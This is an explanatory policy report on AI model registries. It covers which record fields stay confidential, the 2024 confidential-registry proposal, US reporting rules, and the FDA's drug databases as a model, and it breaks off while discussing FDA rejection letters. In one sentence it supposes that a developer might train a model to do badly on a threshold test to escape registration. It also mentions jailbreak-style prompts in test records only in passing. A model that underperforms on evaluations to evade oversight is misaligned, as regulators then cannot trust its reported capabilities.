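# Public and confidential parts of an AI model registry

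## What a model registry holds and who may read it

An AI model registry is a central government database of AI models or their developers, to which developers must by law send filings. Each model or developer has a record made up of a public entry, which anyone can search and read, and a confidential record, which only authorised officials may read.

Governments already run such databases or have passed laws to create them, and the databases differ a good deal. New York law provides for a register of large frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general models. The European Union's AI Act sets up a database of high-risk AI systems. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares two others and finds them nearly opposite. China collects detailed technical files on private companies' algorithms and publishes a few lines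 about each. The United Kingdom has its own departments describe the algorithmic tools they use and publishes the full descriptions by default.

Registers are much older than AI. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) points out that corporations, securities brokers, companies that handle civilian nuclear material and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens all register. A company that registers must name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so anyone with a claim against it knows where to deliver them. Registration in dangerous trades requires more information. A US laboratory that works with listed pathogens and toxins must report which of them it handles, who has access and what security it keeps, and inspectors then confirm the answers, according to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues,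 2024).

Engineers also use the term "model registry", typically for a company's private catalogue of trained models, which developers use to track versions and compare training runs, as the research group Convergence Analysis notes in its 2024 review of AI regulation. Outsiders do not read this catalogue. A good one does reduce the cost of reporting to a government registry, because the developer already has many of the facts that the government would ask for.

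### Registration, licensing and approval

Registration records that a developer made a filing. Approval means an authority judged the product fit for sale. A licence determines who may carry out an activity, as with lawyers, insurance companies and hospitals.

People confuse registration with approval because registration can be compulsory even when no one judges the model. Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to outlaw the use of unregistered large models, with removal from the register as one penalty for a deceptive filing. Such a law would keep unregistered models off the market, but no official would have examined the registered ones and found them safe. A registration number shows only that a company filed some papers. Customers can easily read more into it, and the company's marketing staff will have little reason to correct them.

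A registry's name is a poor guide to whether a developer needs approval before launch. China's system is called "filing" and "registration" in translation, but Pi and colleagues class it as pre-market approval because failure to complete it can keep a service from launching. In the UK, no regulator reviews an entry, and a department that leaves a tool out of the register may keep using it. A 2026 US executive order is a mixed case. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), it lets developers give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models but does not require it, and the government gains no power to approve or block a launch.

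An authority that approves models has to hold the evidence for its decisions, which may include test reports, security plans and descriptions of training data. A registry that only records filings can hold much less information, so less can leak from it.

### The fields of a record

McKernon and colleagues considered each possible field while drafting their proposal for a confidential national registry with a small public check. The simplest fields, which establish identity, are the developer's legal name and contact details, the model's name and version, and the release date. Most of this information is already public. Versions are harder to record because a model name usually covers more than one model. "GPT-3" at its publication meant eight models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest, and the name later covered at least fifty. A registry therefore needs a unique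 identifier, a number or code that ties one registered item to one record, and a rule for when a changed model needs a new record.

Three fields measure a model's scale. Size is the number of parameters, the values inside a model that training adjusts. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so a record may list both the total and the active number. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers can calculate it fairly easily from their hardware and training time, which is one reason laws often use it as a threshold. New York's threshold for a frontier model is more than 10^26 operations. The amount of training data is measured in tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. A record may also include the kind of data the developer used and its source. Developers guard the source closely, partly because disclosing it can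 expose them to lawsuits.

Architecture is how the model's components fit together. A description that a non-expert can follow gives little information, and a precise one is hard for officials to verify and valuable to competitors. Hardware covers the chips and data centres. Security measures are mainly those that protect the weights, the file of trained parameters, since anyone who copies that file has the model. Test results show what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The last two fields cover the uses that the developer intends or has found for the model, and the monitoring it does after release, including which signs of trouble it watches for and how it responds to them.

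A registry can also give different readers the same fact at different levels of detail. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models was published in its final form in July 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Under its *Model Documentation Form*, the exact parameter count goes to the EU's AI Office, while national authorities and businesses that build on the model get only a range, such as "100B—500B". The AI Office can ask for training compute to two significant figures and national authorities can ask for its order of magnitude, but the businesses don't receive it at all.

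In a fictional example, a developer called Alder Reach, Inc. registers a model called Heron 2.1, which customers use over the internet. The model's record includes a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes.

| Field | What Alder Reach files | A coarser version | Main ground for withholding the exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and contact | Alder Reach, Inc.; registered address; name and mobile number of the safety officer on call | Company name, address and general contact line | Personal data |
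| Model name and version | Heron 2.1; identifier MR-0147; hash of the weights file | The same | None |
| Release date | 14 September 2026 | The same | None once the model is out |
| Size | 2.1 × 10^12 parameters, 4.2 × 10^11 of them active | More than 10^12 parameters | Trade secret |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10^26 operations, later fine-tuning included | More than 10^26 operations | Trade secret |
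| Training data | 8.5 × 10^13 tokens; list of 61 sources | Text and code from web crawling, licensed collections and users | Trade secret |
| Architecture | Number and type of layers; one new memory component | Transformer (the standard design for language models) | Trade secret |
| Hardware | 60,000 chips at two sites, with street addresses | Own data centres | Hazardous information |
| Security measures | Who can reach the weights and how; two flaws still open after an outside test | Name of the security standard that the company follows | Hazardous information |
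| Test results | Full reports, with one style of prompt that still defeats the safeguards | List of tests and summary scores | Hazardous information |
| Uses | General assistant for writing and programming | The same | None |
| Monitoring after release | Signs of misuse, and the thresholds at which staff close an account | A statement that staff watch for misuse, with an address for complaints | Hazardous information |

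### Who reads a registry

Members of the public mostly want to know whether Heron 2.1 is on the register and who is responsible for it. The less detailed versions of the table's first three rows are enough for that.

A business that buys access to a model has to check that the version on offer is the one on the register, especially if the law forbids it from using unregistered models. It also needs to know what the model does badly before building a product on it. None of this information has to be public. Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, developers give such facts directly to the businesses that build on their models. Barring exceptional circumstances, they also answer further requests within 14 days, providing only what the business needs and protecting trade secrets.

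Researchers and journalists compare records, so they want many dated records in one format and a good search tool. The UK register lets them filter by organisation, function, deployment phase and region, but it held only about eighty records by 2025. Pi and colleagues cite a case in which civil society groups used its entries to investigate the government's algorithms.

A regulator needs the exact values, an emergency contact and the power to demand the documents behind a figure. Less obviously, officials in other states may need access too, because a developer may file in only one place while people everywhere use its model. Narayan (2026) suggested in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that US states could share confidential safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulation. However, each extra recipient adds another place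 from which a report can leak.

### Grounds for withholding a field, and what it costs

The most common ground for confidentiality is confidential business information, which means commercial facts, including trade secrets, that a law protects from disclosure after a company files them. Alder Reach's new memory component is a clear example. Other facts lose their commercial value quickly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when developers use a model for their own research, they first tell regulators and auditors how it relates to their public models, and tell everyone else after a short delay. For more sensitive details, the paper recommends publishing a summary or a redacted version, with protected passages removed, and giving the full account to regulators and trusted outsiders.

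Hazardous information means facts that would help someone attack a developer, steal a model or misuse it. The street addresses, open security flaws and working prompt in Heron's record are all hazardous, and few people would argue for publishing them. McKernon and colleagues also count size, compute and training data as hazardous, partly because signs of progress may push rivals to hurry and neglect safety. That argument is weaker, because a product launch is a far more visible sign of progress than a parameter count, and nobody proposes to keep launches secret.

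The personal data ground is the easiest to satisfy, because an office address can usually replace a name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that privacy laws in many jurisdictions have already reduced the personal details shown in public registers. The law enforcement ground protects police methods and open investigations. It applies more often to a particular use of a model than to the model itself. Heron's own entry would reveal nothing about police work, but an entry about a police force that used Heron to sort tips from informants might. The EU database has a non-public section for such systems. UK departments use the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to decide what is too sensitive to publish.

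One drawback of withholding registry information is that outsiders may have no other source for it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers publish, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque topics. Six of the thirteen companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, according to the results page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies also delayed or never released some documents they had led people to expect. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google's delay in publishing documentation for Gemini 2.5 drew questions from British lawmakers.

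Keeping a registry field confidential also stops unpaid checkers, such as academics, competitors and former employees, from spotting false figures in it. The government must then guard the confidential data, which it may do badly. In 2015, intruders took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management.

Critics cited by Pi and colleagues call many public registers "transparency theater" because the entries are too general to help anyone challenge a decision, and may even create unearned trust. A general public entry for Heron could have the same effect. Readers would be reassured that it "follows a recognised security standard" but would not see the two open flaws, which are in the confidential record.

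### Two questions for every field

Two things matter for each field of a registry: who can see it and how anyone knows it is true. A field can be open to the public without being independently verified. Anyone can read the UK register, but each department vouches for its own entries through a senior official, and no regulator verifies them. China's officials receive far more information and review it, though Pi and colleagues doubt whether they can fully verify such detailed files.

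The title of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) sums up the approach of California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to test the companies' claims. Dated filings also help because they record what a developer claimed at the time. Charnock and colleagues note that others can then compare the developer's later statements and conduct with that record.

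An official can check some entries using only the record itself. For a model of Heron's type, training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so Heron's 4.2 × 10^11 active parameters and 8.5 × 10^13 tokens imply about 2.1 × 10^26 operations. Alder Reach filed 2.4 × 10^26, and fine-tuning could plausibly account for the difference. If the figures disagreed by a factor of ten, the official would have good reason to contact the company. An official is more likely to catch careless errors this way than fraud, since a developer can choose three false numbers that fit together. Competitors can use the same arithmetic to estimate the amount of training data from the active parameters and the compute, so a registry that publishes exact figures for two of these fields more or less reveals the third.

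## The 2024 proposal: a confidential registry with a public check

In September 2024 McKernon and colleagues proposed a national registry that would keep nearly all of a model's record confidential. Approved officials could read the whole record, while the public could learn only whether a particular developer had registered a particular model. They included this public check because of how they wanted registration to be enforced, but it probably reveals too little for that purpose.

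### From a short article to a full design

The idea goes back to an article that Hadfield and colleagues published in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. At the time, governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. The article proposed a registry for models slightly more capable than GPT-4. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or data files. A secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first, perhaps under existing export-control law.

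A draft of the EU's AI Act would have put details of such models in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues thought some commercial details deserved protection, and left wider public disclosure to possible later policies.

Their ban on using unregistered models would have applied to companies, individuals and governments. Buyers could ask the developer for evidence of registration, but the article did not explain how they would know it was genuine. Hadfield co-wrote the 2024 report, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly contributed to it. The report added a public search tool and worked out the rest of the design field by field.

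### What developers would file

McKernon and colleagues wanted the registry to collect mostly facts that developers already have. It would not license anyone, set a safety standard or require any particular test, because they judged existing tests of dangerous capabilities too immature to support a standard. Developers would share the results of any tests they had run.

| Field | What the developer would file | What it could leave out |
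|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, address, emergency contact, a unique name for each version, and whether that version is still on the market | Ownership, revenue and main clients |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can get the weights, training data or source code | – |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and the average number active in use | – |
| Training compute | Total operations, fine-tuning included, to within 10% | – |
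| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data chosen from a list | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, number and types of layers, major innovations, any external memory | Exact configuration |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, and the name of any cloud provider | Locations and detailed equipment lists |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and source code | – |
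| Test results | Methods and results, including successful attempts to get past safeguards | Tests it has not run |
| Uses | A few plain sentences, with links to public documentation | A full list of possible uses |
| Monitoring | Which signs of trouble it tracks, and what response each one triggers | – |

The report is inconsistent about training data. Its summary lists "provenance" among the required fields, but the detailed recommendation leaves out data sources at first because developers would resist disclosing them. The report has a better reason for leaving out hardware locations. Officials have no immediate need for them, and a saboteur could use them if the registry leaked.

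A developer would have to register a model that passed any of four thresholds. The first three are 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data and 10^12 active parameters. The fourth is a lower compute threshold of 10^23 operations, which applies to models trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or shown to make dangerous work in such a field easier. The fields include biology, chemical weapons, nuclear technology, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy and improve itself.

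The fictional Heron 2.1 would qualify only on compute, with 2.4 × 10^26 operations, because its 8.5 × 10^13 tokens and 4.2 × 10^11 active parameters are below the other two thresholds. Compute would usually determine whether a model qualifies. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model that just reached both the data and parameter thresholds would need about 6 × 10^26 operations, well over the compute threshold. A model could pass the data threshold without passing the compute threshold only if it had fewer than about 1.7 × 10^11 active parameters.

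The fourth threshold is much harder to apply. GPT-3, a model from 2020, already took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and programming skill is useful for hacking. On a broad reading, many ordinary models make cyberattacks easier and would have to be registered.

### When they would file

Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it. Other registries require earlier filing. Drug companies must file with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before clinical trials begin, and pesticide makers must register a product before they manufacture it. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for example if someone steals its weights. They still chose the later date because earlier filings would be less reliable and developers build many models they never release. As a result, a developer that kept a powerful model for its own use would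 not have to register it.

Developers would review their entries twice a year, confirming that they were still accurate or correcting them. McKernon and colleagues thought yearly reviews would leave entries out of date and quarterly reviews would put developers under constant pressure.

Similar models could share one entry as a "family", much as the FDA lets a company file several strengths of one drug together. The family's record would describe its most capable version on each measure. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the best earlier version by some margin (the report suggests 20%). Otherwise the developer would just report the new version's name. If Alder Reach trained Heron 2.2 with 2.7 × 10^26 operations, 12.5% more than Heron 2.1, it would only have to report the name. If it used 3 × 10^26, an increase of 25%, it would have to submit a full filing.

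Read literally, this rule would allow five releases, each with 15% more compute than the last, to double the compute without a single full filing. The half-yearly review should catch this if developers take it seriously. The report also limits how long a family can last, although it gives two years in one place and appears to allow three in another.

Developers would be tempted to put all their models into one family to save work. To discourage this, the report proposes that any requirement triggered by one version apply to every version in the family. A single version with dangerous capabilities could then force a developer to tighten security for all of them.

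### How the buyer's duty opens the registry

A developer that failed to register or filed false information would face a daily fine or one set as a percentage of annual turnover. The proposal doesn't specify the percentage, but it mentions the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of global turnover, and Pfizer's $2.3 billion fine in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, which was 4.6% of the company's turnover.

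The report relies more on buyers, who would do much of the enforcement. Anyone who used a model above the thresholds would have to check that it was registered, and could be fined for not checking. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and US pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug. An unregistered developer would lose sales even if no official noticed it. In practice the duty would fall mainly on businesses, because prosecuting every individual who used a chatbot would waste public money.

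This duty makes a completely confidential registry impossible, because a government can't reasonably fine a company for using an unregistered model if the company can't find out which models are registered. Buyers need a searchable list that gives each model's unique identifier as well as its name. A dishonest developer could still copy another model's identifier, so McKernon and colleagues also suggest digital certificates, like those that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. They suggest a logo as well, which developers could display in their products.

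The list would reveal very little. Heron's entry would show that it had passed at least one of the thresholds, but not which. The timing could matter more, since developers register before launch and an early entry would reveal a new product. The registry could avoid this by publishing the entry on launch day.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, limited the penalties to commercial buyers but extended their duty, suggesting that their software might check a model's registration every time it sent the model a request. Suspending a registration would then work as an "off-switch". If one developer discovered a dangerous capability that its competitors had not tested for, officials could quickly stop the use of the models concerned.

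An off-switch needs a public entry that shows a model's current status and a server that rarely fails. If the server went down, buyers would have to choose between halting their services and using a model they couldn't check. Suspension would also have little effect on a model whose weights anyone can download. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs such a model only for its own purposes should have to check it.

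### Reasons for keeping the rest closed

McKernon and colleagues argue that confidentiality, besides protecting trade secrets and hazardous information, makes a registry easier to design and quicker to enact. A private registry faces less public scrutiny, and developers would resist it less. It is also legally simpler, because no one has to work out in advance which facts the law allows the government to publish.

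The last two reasons have some merit. If developers fight a registry for years, it collects nothing in the meantime, and officials would benefit from even a confidential record of who is building what. But these are reasons to set up a registry quickly, and they apply equally to every field, however harmless. According to the report, much of the basic information about developers is already public. The proposed "uses" field consists partly of links to public web pages, and keeping those links secret would protect no trade secrets.

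The report says registries should "initially" be confidential but sets no date or condition for opening them further. Developers and officials would get used to confidentiality, and a later government that wanted to publish more would face the resistance that the registry's founders had avoided.

Hadfield's 2026 defence of confidentiality is more principled. She argues that a model registry should make AI development visible to the state, and that other laws can deal with informing the public. She points out that tax authorities see commercial details that nobody expects them to publish. But tax authorities also audit people, and the proposed registry would start without a comparable programme for checking what developers file.

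Keeping registry entries confidential also requires legal protection, in addition to a secure computer. In the United States, anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, and financial analysts use such requests to study companies. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, note that scholars have described this practice as legalised corporate espionage. A registry law would have to specify which fields are exempt from such requests.

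### What a missing entry means

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model called Wren but can't find it on the public list. Wren might be registered under another name. If it isn't registered and was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, it is exempt and the hospital may use it. If it isn't registered and was trained with 1.1 × 10^26, its developer has broken the law, and the hospital would also break the law by using it. The hospital can't tell which case applies because the number of training operations is confidential.

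McKernon and colleagues say that buyers need not check models that fall below the thresholds. This limit on the duty is sensible, but it assumes that buyers already know which models those are. McKernon and colleagues partly address this by proposing that large customers ask developers to guarantee by contract that a model is registered or that it "demonstrably" does not need to be.

A guarantee would let the hospital sue if Wren's developer had lied, but it wouldn't help the hospital detect the lie, because a dishonest developer would sign it as readily as an honest one. The word "demonstrably" is also awkward, since the simplest way to demonstrate that Wren is exempt is to reveal its size, compute and training data.

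Cautious buyers might then avoid every model that was not on the list, which would hurt the small developers the thresholds are supposed to spare. Other buyers might assume that any missing model was exempt, and the duty to check would achieve little. A court could hardly punish buyers for that assumption unless the developer was so well known that they should have been suspicious.

A very capable model could also be lawfully missing from the list. The report cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model trained in December 2026 with roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations would match one trained with the full amount in September 2024. McKernon and colleagues expected this problem and wanted officials to keep revising the thresholds, but each revision would again change what a missing entry means.

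Numerical thresholds are at least clearer than verbal definitions. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a study of registers with a focus on Germany, describes how registers struggle to decide what counts as an AI system. The EU acknowledges in its guidelines that no exhaustive list is possible. A simple scoring formula used to decide who receives benefits could do serious harm and still fall outside the definition, so citizens could learn very little from its absence from a register.

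A missing entry is no longer ambiguous if everyone in a market has to register. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes such a rule for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A regulator would make registration a condition of taking part in a regulated activity, so a missing entry would mean that an agent was not allowed to take part. Each company's supervising software would then block messages to and from any agent without a valid registration.

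Extending that rule to all models would produce an enormous registry. Guha and colleagues counted more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. A less burdensome fix would be a public list of exemptions, where a developer that sells to businesses would declare that its model is below every threshold. The declaration could be false, but it would be public and dated, and making a false one could be an offence. The public would learn only that the model was below the thresholds.

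### Who would check a closed registry

Less public scrutiny helps officials who are trying to set up a registry, but it takes away one way for everyone else to find out whether the registry works.

Reporting rules can go unenforced, as they have for US clinical trials. Sponsors must record their results in a federal database and can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of a sample of trials violated the reporting rules, while officials avoided punishing anyone. Because that database is public, outsiders could compare sponsors' filings with the legal requirements. In the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, outsiders would see only a list of names, so they could not tell whether the confidential records were late or incomplete.

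False figures would be even harder to find. The report says that filed compute should be within 10% of an independent assessment, but it does not provide for anyone to make one. Guha and colleagues warn that some claims can be checked only through detailed audits, which regulators may have neither the power nor the staff to carry out.

Compulsory registration may still make companies more honest. Guha and colleagues point to evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. They also suggest that developers register their planned tests before running them, another practice borrowed from clinical trials. If a developer then reported only its good results, others could see that some were missing. This fits the 2024 proposal well, because it requires no particular test, and even a confidential version would help officials.

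### The stamp

McKernon and colleagues at one point call their suggested logo a "stamp of approval", although their registry would not approve anything. They also compare it to the padlock that browsers have shown beside a website's address. That comparison fits, perhaps in a way they did not intend, because the padlock shows only that the connection is secure, and a fraudulent shop can have one too.

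The report warns elsewhere about "safety-washing", in which weak tests persuade the public that a model is safe. A government logo on a model that no official has tested could have the same effect. The report models its public list partly on the FDA's searchable database of approved drugs, where an entry does mean that officials judged the product.

The report proposes a public education programme to teach buyers to recognise the logo and check a registration, and says the buyer's duty could begin 6 to 12 months after the registry opens. The programme would also have to teach buyers what registration does not cover. Plain wording beside the logo, such as "registered, not assessed for safety", would be cheaper and harder to miss, though developers might not want to display it.

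### Wider criticism of registration

The 2024 report attracted little public debate. McKernon and colleagues posted a summary to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, but it received no comments. The most substantial published criticism is the chapter on registration by Guha and colleagues, which cites the 2023 article. Cuéllar co-wrote both the chapter and the article, so the criticism comes partly from one of the idea's originators.

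Guha and colleagues doubt that compute and size are good measures of risk. Better training methods can give a small model abilities that once required a large one, and users can add abilities after release through fine-tuning or extra software. They also expect developers to evade thresholds. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit. A developer could similarly stop training just short of 10^26 operations or, if the threshold were a test score, train its model to do badly on the test.

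Their other main concern is the burden on small developers and researchers. Much of what outsiders know about large models comes from academic and open-source work, so rules that discourage this work could leave the government knowing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a short version of their argument, raises the same worry about registration as about licensing, that it would strengthen a few rich companies. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical expertise that AI governance needs, also lists mandatory registration among policies that could backfire if badly designed.

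The 2024 design addresses part of this. High thresholds would exempt most academic work, grouping models into families would reduce repeated filings, and developers could submit test results they already have. The design does much less about verification. Guha and colleagues conclude that registration is most useful when tied to a particular government decision, whereas McKernon and colleagues want governments to collect the information first and use it to work out which decisions to make.

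### The federal reporting order and what followed it

The United States briefly had a reporting requirement of its own. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report their security measures and the results of certain safety tests. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Boak (2024) reported in January 2024, in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that companies were about to begin filing test results. The Defense Production Act gives the federal government powers over industry for national defence.

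In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required quarterly reports from developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the rule's use of computing thresholds.

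The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the draft rule relied mainly on that order and the Defense Production Act, so it lost one of its two main legal bases. The rule apparently never took effect, since Hadfield wrote in 2026 that the United States had no registration system specifically for AI.

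Federal policy has since favoured voluntary review, although a House bill introduced in June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In July, the administration was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release (Hess, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026). In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) that the government had still not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

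## The FDA's drug databases

Drugs@FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of approved drugs, partly inspired the public list in the 2024 proposal but is far more open. Anyone can read the officials' analysis of why they approved a drug, which often runs to several hundred pages. The FDA keeps other facts confidential, such as how a company makes its drug and, sometimes, whether it has applied for approval. The FDA also runs databases in which an entry shows only that a company sent in a form, and a light model registry would be more like those.

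### One drug's file

Drugs@FDA lists Ozempic, Novo Nordisk's injection for type 2 diabetes, under application number 209637, which the FDA approved on 5 December 2017. The database identifies records by application number because neither the brand nor the ingredient would do so reliably. Novo Nordisk sells the same active ingredient, semaglutide, as a tablet called Rybelsus (213051) and as a weight-loss injection called Wegovy (215256). When Ozempic changed, the FDA kept its number and added dated supplements, including one in 2020 for preventing heart attacks and strokes and one in 2022 for a higher dose. An AI registry could handle versions similarly, with one identifier for each product and a dated line for each change.

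The approval letter sets out what the company may sell and for which patients. It also lists the studies the company must still do, which for Ozempic included a study in children. The label is the official text for doctors, covering uses, doses and side effects. Older labels stay online, so a reader can see when a warning changed.

The FDA also publishes its staff's reviews. *What information is included in FDA Approval Packages?* (2025), a help page from the publisher Elsevier, lists separate parts on medicine, chemistry, pharmacology, statistics and other subjects. Readers can use the reviews to trace a safety concern from the trial to the label. In a two-year trial of Ozempic, 3.0% of patients on the drug had complications of diabetic eye disease, compared with 1.8% on a placebo. FDA reviewers examined the difference, outside advisers discussed it in public, and both percentages went into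 the label's warnings.

Where FDA staff have removed a passage from a review, they leave a blank block marked with the legal ground, usually "(b)(4)", the code for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Readers can therefore see where the missing text was and roughly how long it was. The heaviest redactions tend to be in the chemistry review, which covers how the company makes the drug.

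Federal law requires most of this openness. The FDA must post its approval documents within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. For other drugs, it must post them within 30 days of the third freedom-of-information request for them. The FDA says Drugs@FDA includes most drugs approved since 1939, but has most letters, labels and reviews only from 1998 onwards. It also leaves out vaccines and blood products because another part of the agency regulates them, according to the FDA's *Resources for Information* page. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that a product lacks approval, and buyers would have the same difficulty with a model registry.

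### What the rules keep closed

The main disclosure rule is 21 CFR 314.430 (title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 314.430). Much of it depends on whether the FDA has approved the drug. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), by the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, describes the early stages. Before approval, the FDA will not disclose that an application exists unless someone has already made its existence public. Even then, the data in the application stay confidential, although the FDA may release a summary when the public needs it for a particular issue, typically a meeting of outside advisers. The FDA held such a meeting on Ozempic in October 2017, so the public could read part of the evidence seven weeks before the approval.

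After approval, the FDA still withholds manufacturing methods, quality-control procedures, production and sales figures, and formulas that give ingredient quantities, unless the information is already public. Labels for injections have to state the amounts of inactive ingredients, so anyone can look up how much propylene glycol is in a millilitre of Ozempic. Novo Nordisk's process for making semaglutide at scale, which would be much more useful to a competitor, remains confidential.

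A second rule, 21 CFR 20.61, defines the protected categories. A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its product and that took innovation or substantial effort to develop. It must relate directly to production. Confidential commercial information is a broader category that covers valuable business facts companies customarily keep to themselves. In the record of the fictional Heron 2.1, the design of the new memory component would probably be a trade secret. The amount of training compute fits better under confidential commercial information.

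An agency has more freedom to publish confidential commercial information than trade secrets. The fourth exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act covers both. As CSPI explains, courts currently apply it to commercial information if the company keeps the information confidential and the agency has assured the company that it will do so too. The Department of Justice advises that an agency's silence can count as an assurance. If an agency says on receiving a filing that it will publish certain facts, the exemption should not prevent it from doing so, unless those facts are trade secrets. In practice, the FDA gives no such notice.

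A new registry's filing form can easily state beside each field whether the answer will be public, so developers can't later claim they were promised confidentiality for the public fields. If the agency doesn't specify this at the start, it will find it harder to make those fields public later.

The rule on pending applications is harder to defend than the rule on manufacturing. CSPI cites a study which found that, in 2016, 97.6% of the new drug applications it examined were already public, mostly through press releases and investor filings within a week of submission. For those drugs, the FDA was keeping secret a fact the company had announced. The companies behind the remaining few may care a great deal about secrecy, since it lets a small company fail quietly and try again. The corresponding fact in a model registry is the existence of an unreleased model, which needs protection only until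 the model launches.

### A supplier's secret file

Drug companies often buy ingredients or packaging from suppliers that don't want customers to know their manufacturing methods. The FDA still needs this information, so a supplier can send it directly to the agency in a drug master file. The supplier then authorises particular customers to refer to the file in their applications, and must list the drugs if it limits the authorisation to certain ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), permission to cite the file doesn't entitle a customer to read it, because the usual disclosure rules still apply.

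The FDA publishes a list of drug master files with each file's number, holder and subject. The agency does not approve these files, and ordinarily reviews one only when an application depends on it.

AI has a similar supply chain. Suppose a hospital software company builds a product on Heron and has to register the product. Alder Reach could authorise the company to cite Heron's record, MR-0147. Officials could then read about Heron's training data and unfixed security flaws without the software company seeing that information. Alder Reach would also file the details once instead of answering the same questions for every customer. But an FDA reviewer opens a master file because they have a decision to make on a drug. If registration led to no decision, officials might not read Heron's record for years.

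### Are clinical trial data confidential?

McKernon and colleagues wrote that the FDA's approval database gives the public basic information but keeps "proprietary details, such as clinical trial data" confidential. They are right that the raw data is confidential, but the trial results are public.

The most detailed data describe individual patients, with measurements from each visit. Companies send these data to the FDA, whose statisticians can rerun the analyses. The public doesn't get the data, and it usually doesn't get the clinical study reports either, which are the companies' full accounts of each trial and can run to thousands of pages. An FDA pilot scheme started in 2018 published such reports for only one drug. CSPI wants the FDA to release the reports and to bring its standards closer to those of the European Medicines Agency, which has a policy of publishing them.

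The results are public once the FDA approves the drug. The label gives the main results, and the FDA's reviews add the reviewers' own tables, their doubts and sometimes their disagreements. For studies in children, the FDA must release its medical and statistical reviews by a fixed deadline, even if it hasn't approved the application. An application must also include a summary about as detailed as a scientific journal article, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The FDA or the company may use this summary to prepare a public account of the basis for approval.

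Some of the confidentiality is also temporary. The FDA's *New drug and antibiotic regulations* explains that safety and effectiveness data become open to disclosure once a generic copy of the drug could legally be sold. By then the company has lost the main commercial advantage that secrecy protected. A reader may still have to request the data and wait for officials to redact them, so the rule gives less access than it seems to. But it is more definite than the 2024 proposal, which names no event that would make a confidential field public.

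| Part of the file | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the application | Closed unless already public | Public |
| Label | Closed | Public |
| FDA reviews | Closed, apart from summaries for meetings of advisers and reviews of studies in children | Public, with redactions |
| Clinical study reports | Closed | Mostly closed |
| Data on individual patients | Closed | Closed |
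| Manufacturing methods | Closed | Closed |
| Contents of drug master files | Closed | Closed |

An AI registry could divide test results the same way, but someone would have to make sure that the public summary matched the full report. FDA reviewers write much of the public account themselves after reading the evidence.

### What companies said about rejections

When the FDA decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. For years it treated these letters as confidential unless it later approved the drug. Patients and investors learned of a rejection only if the company disclosed it.

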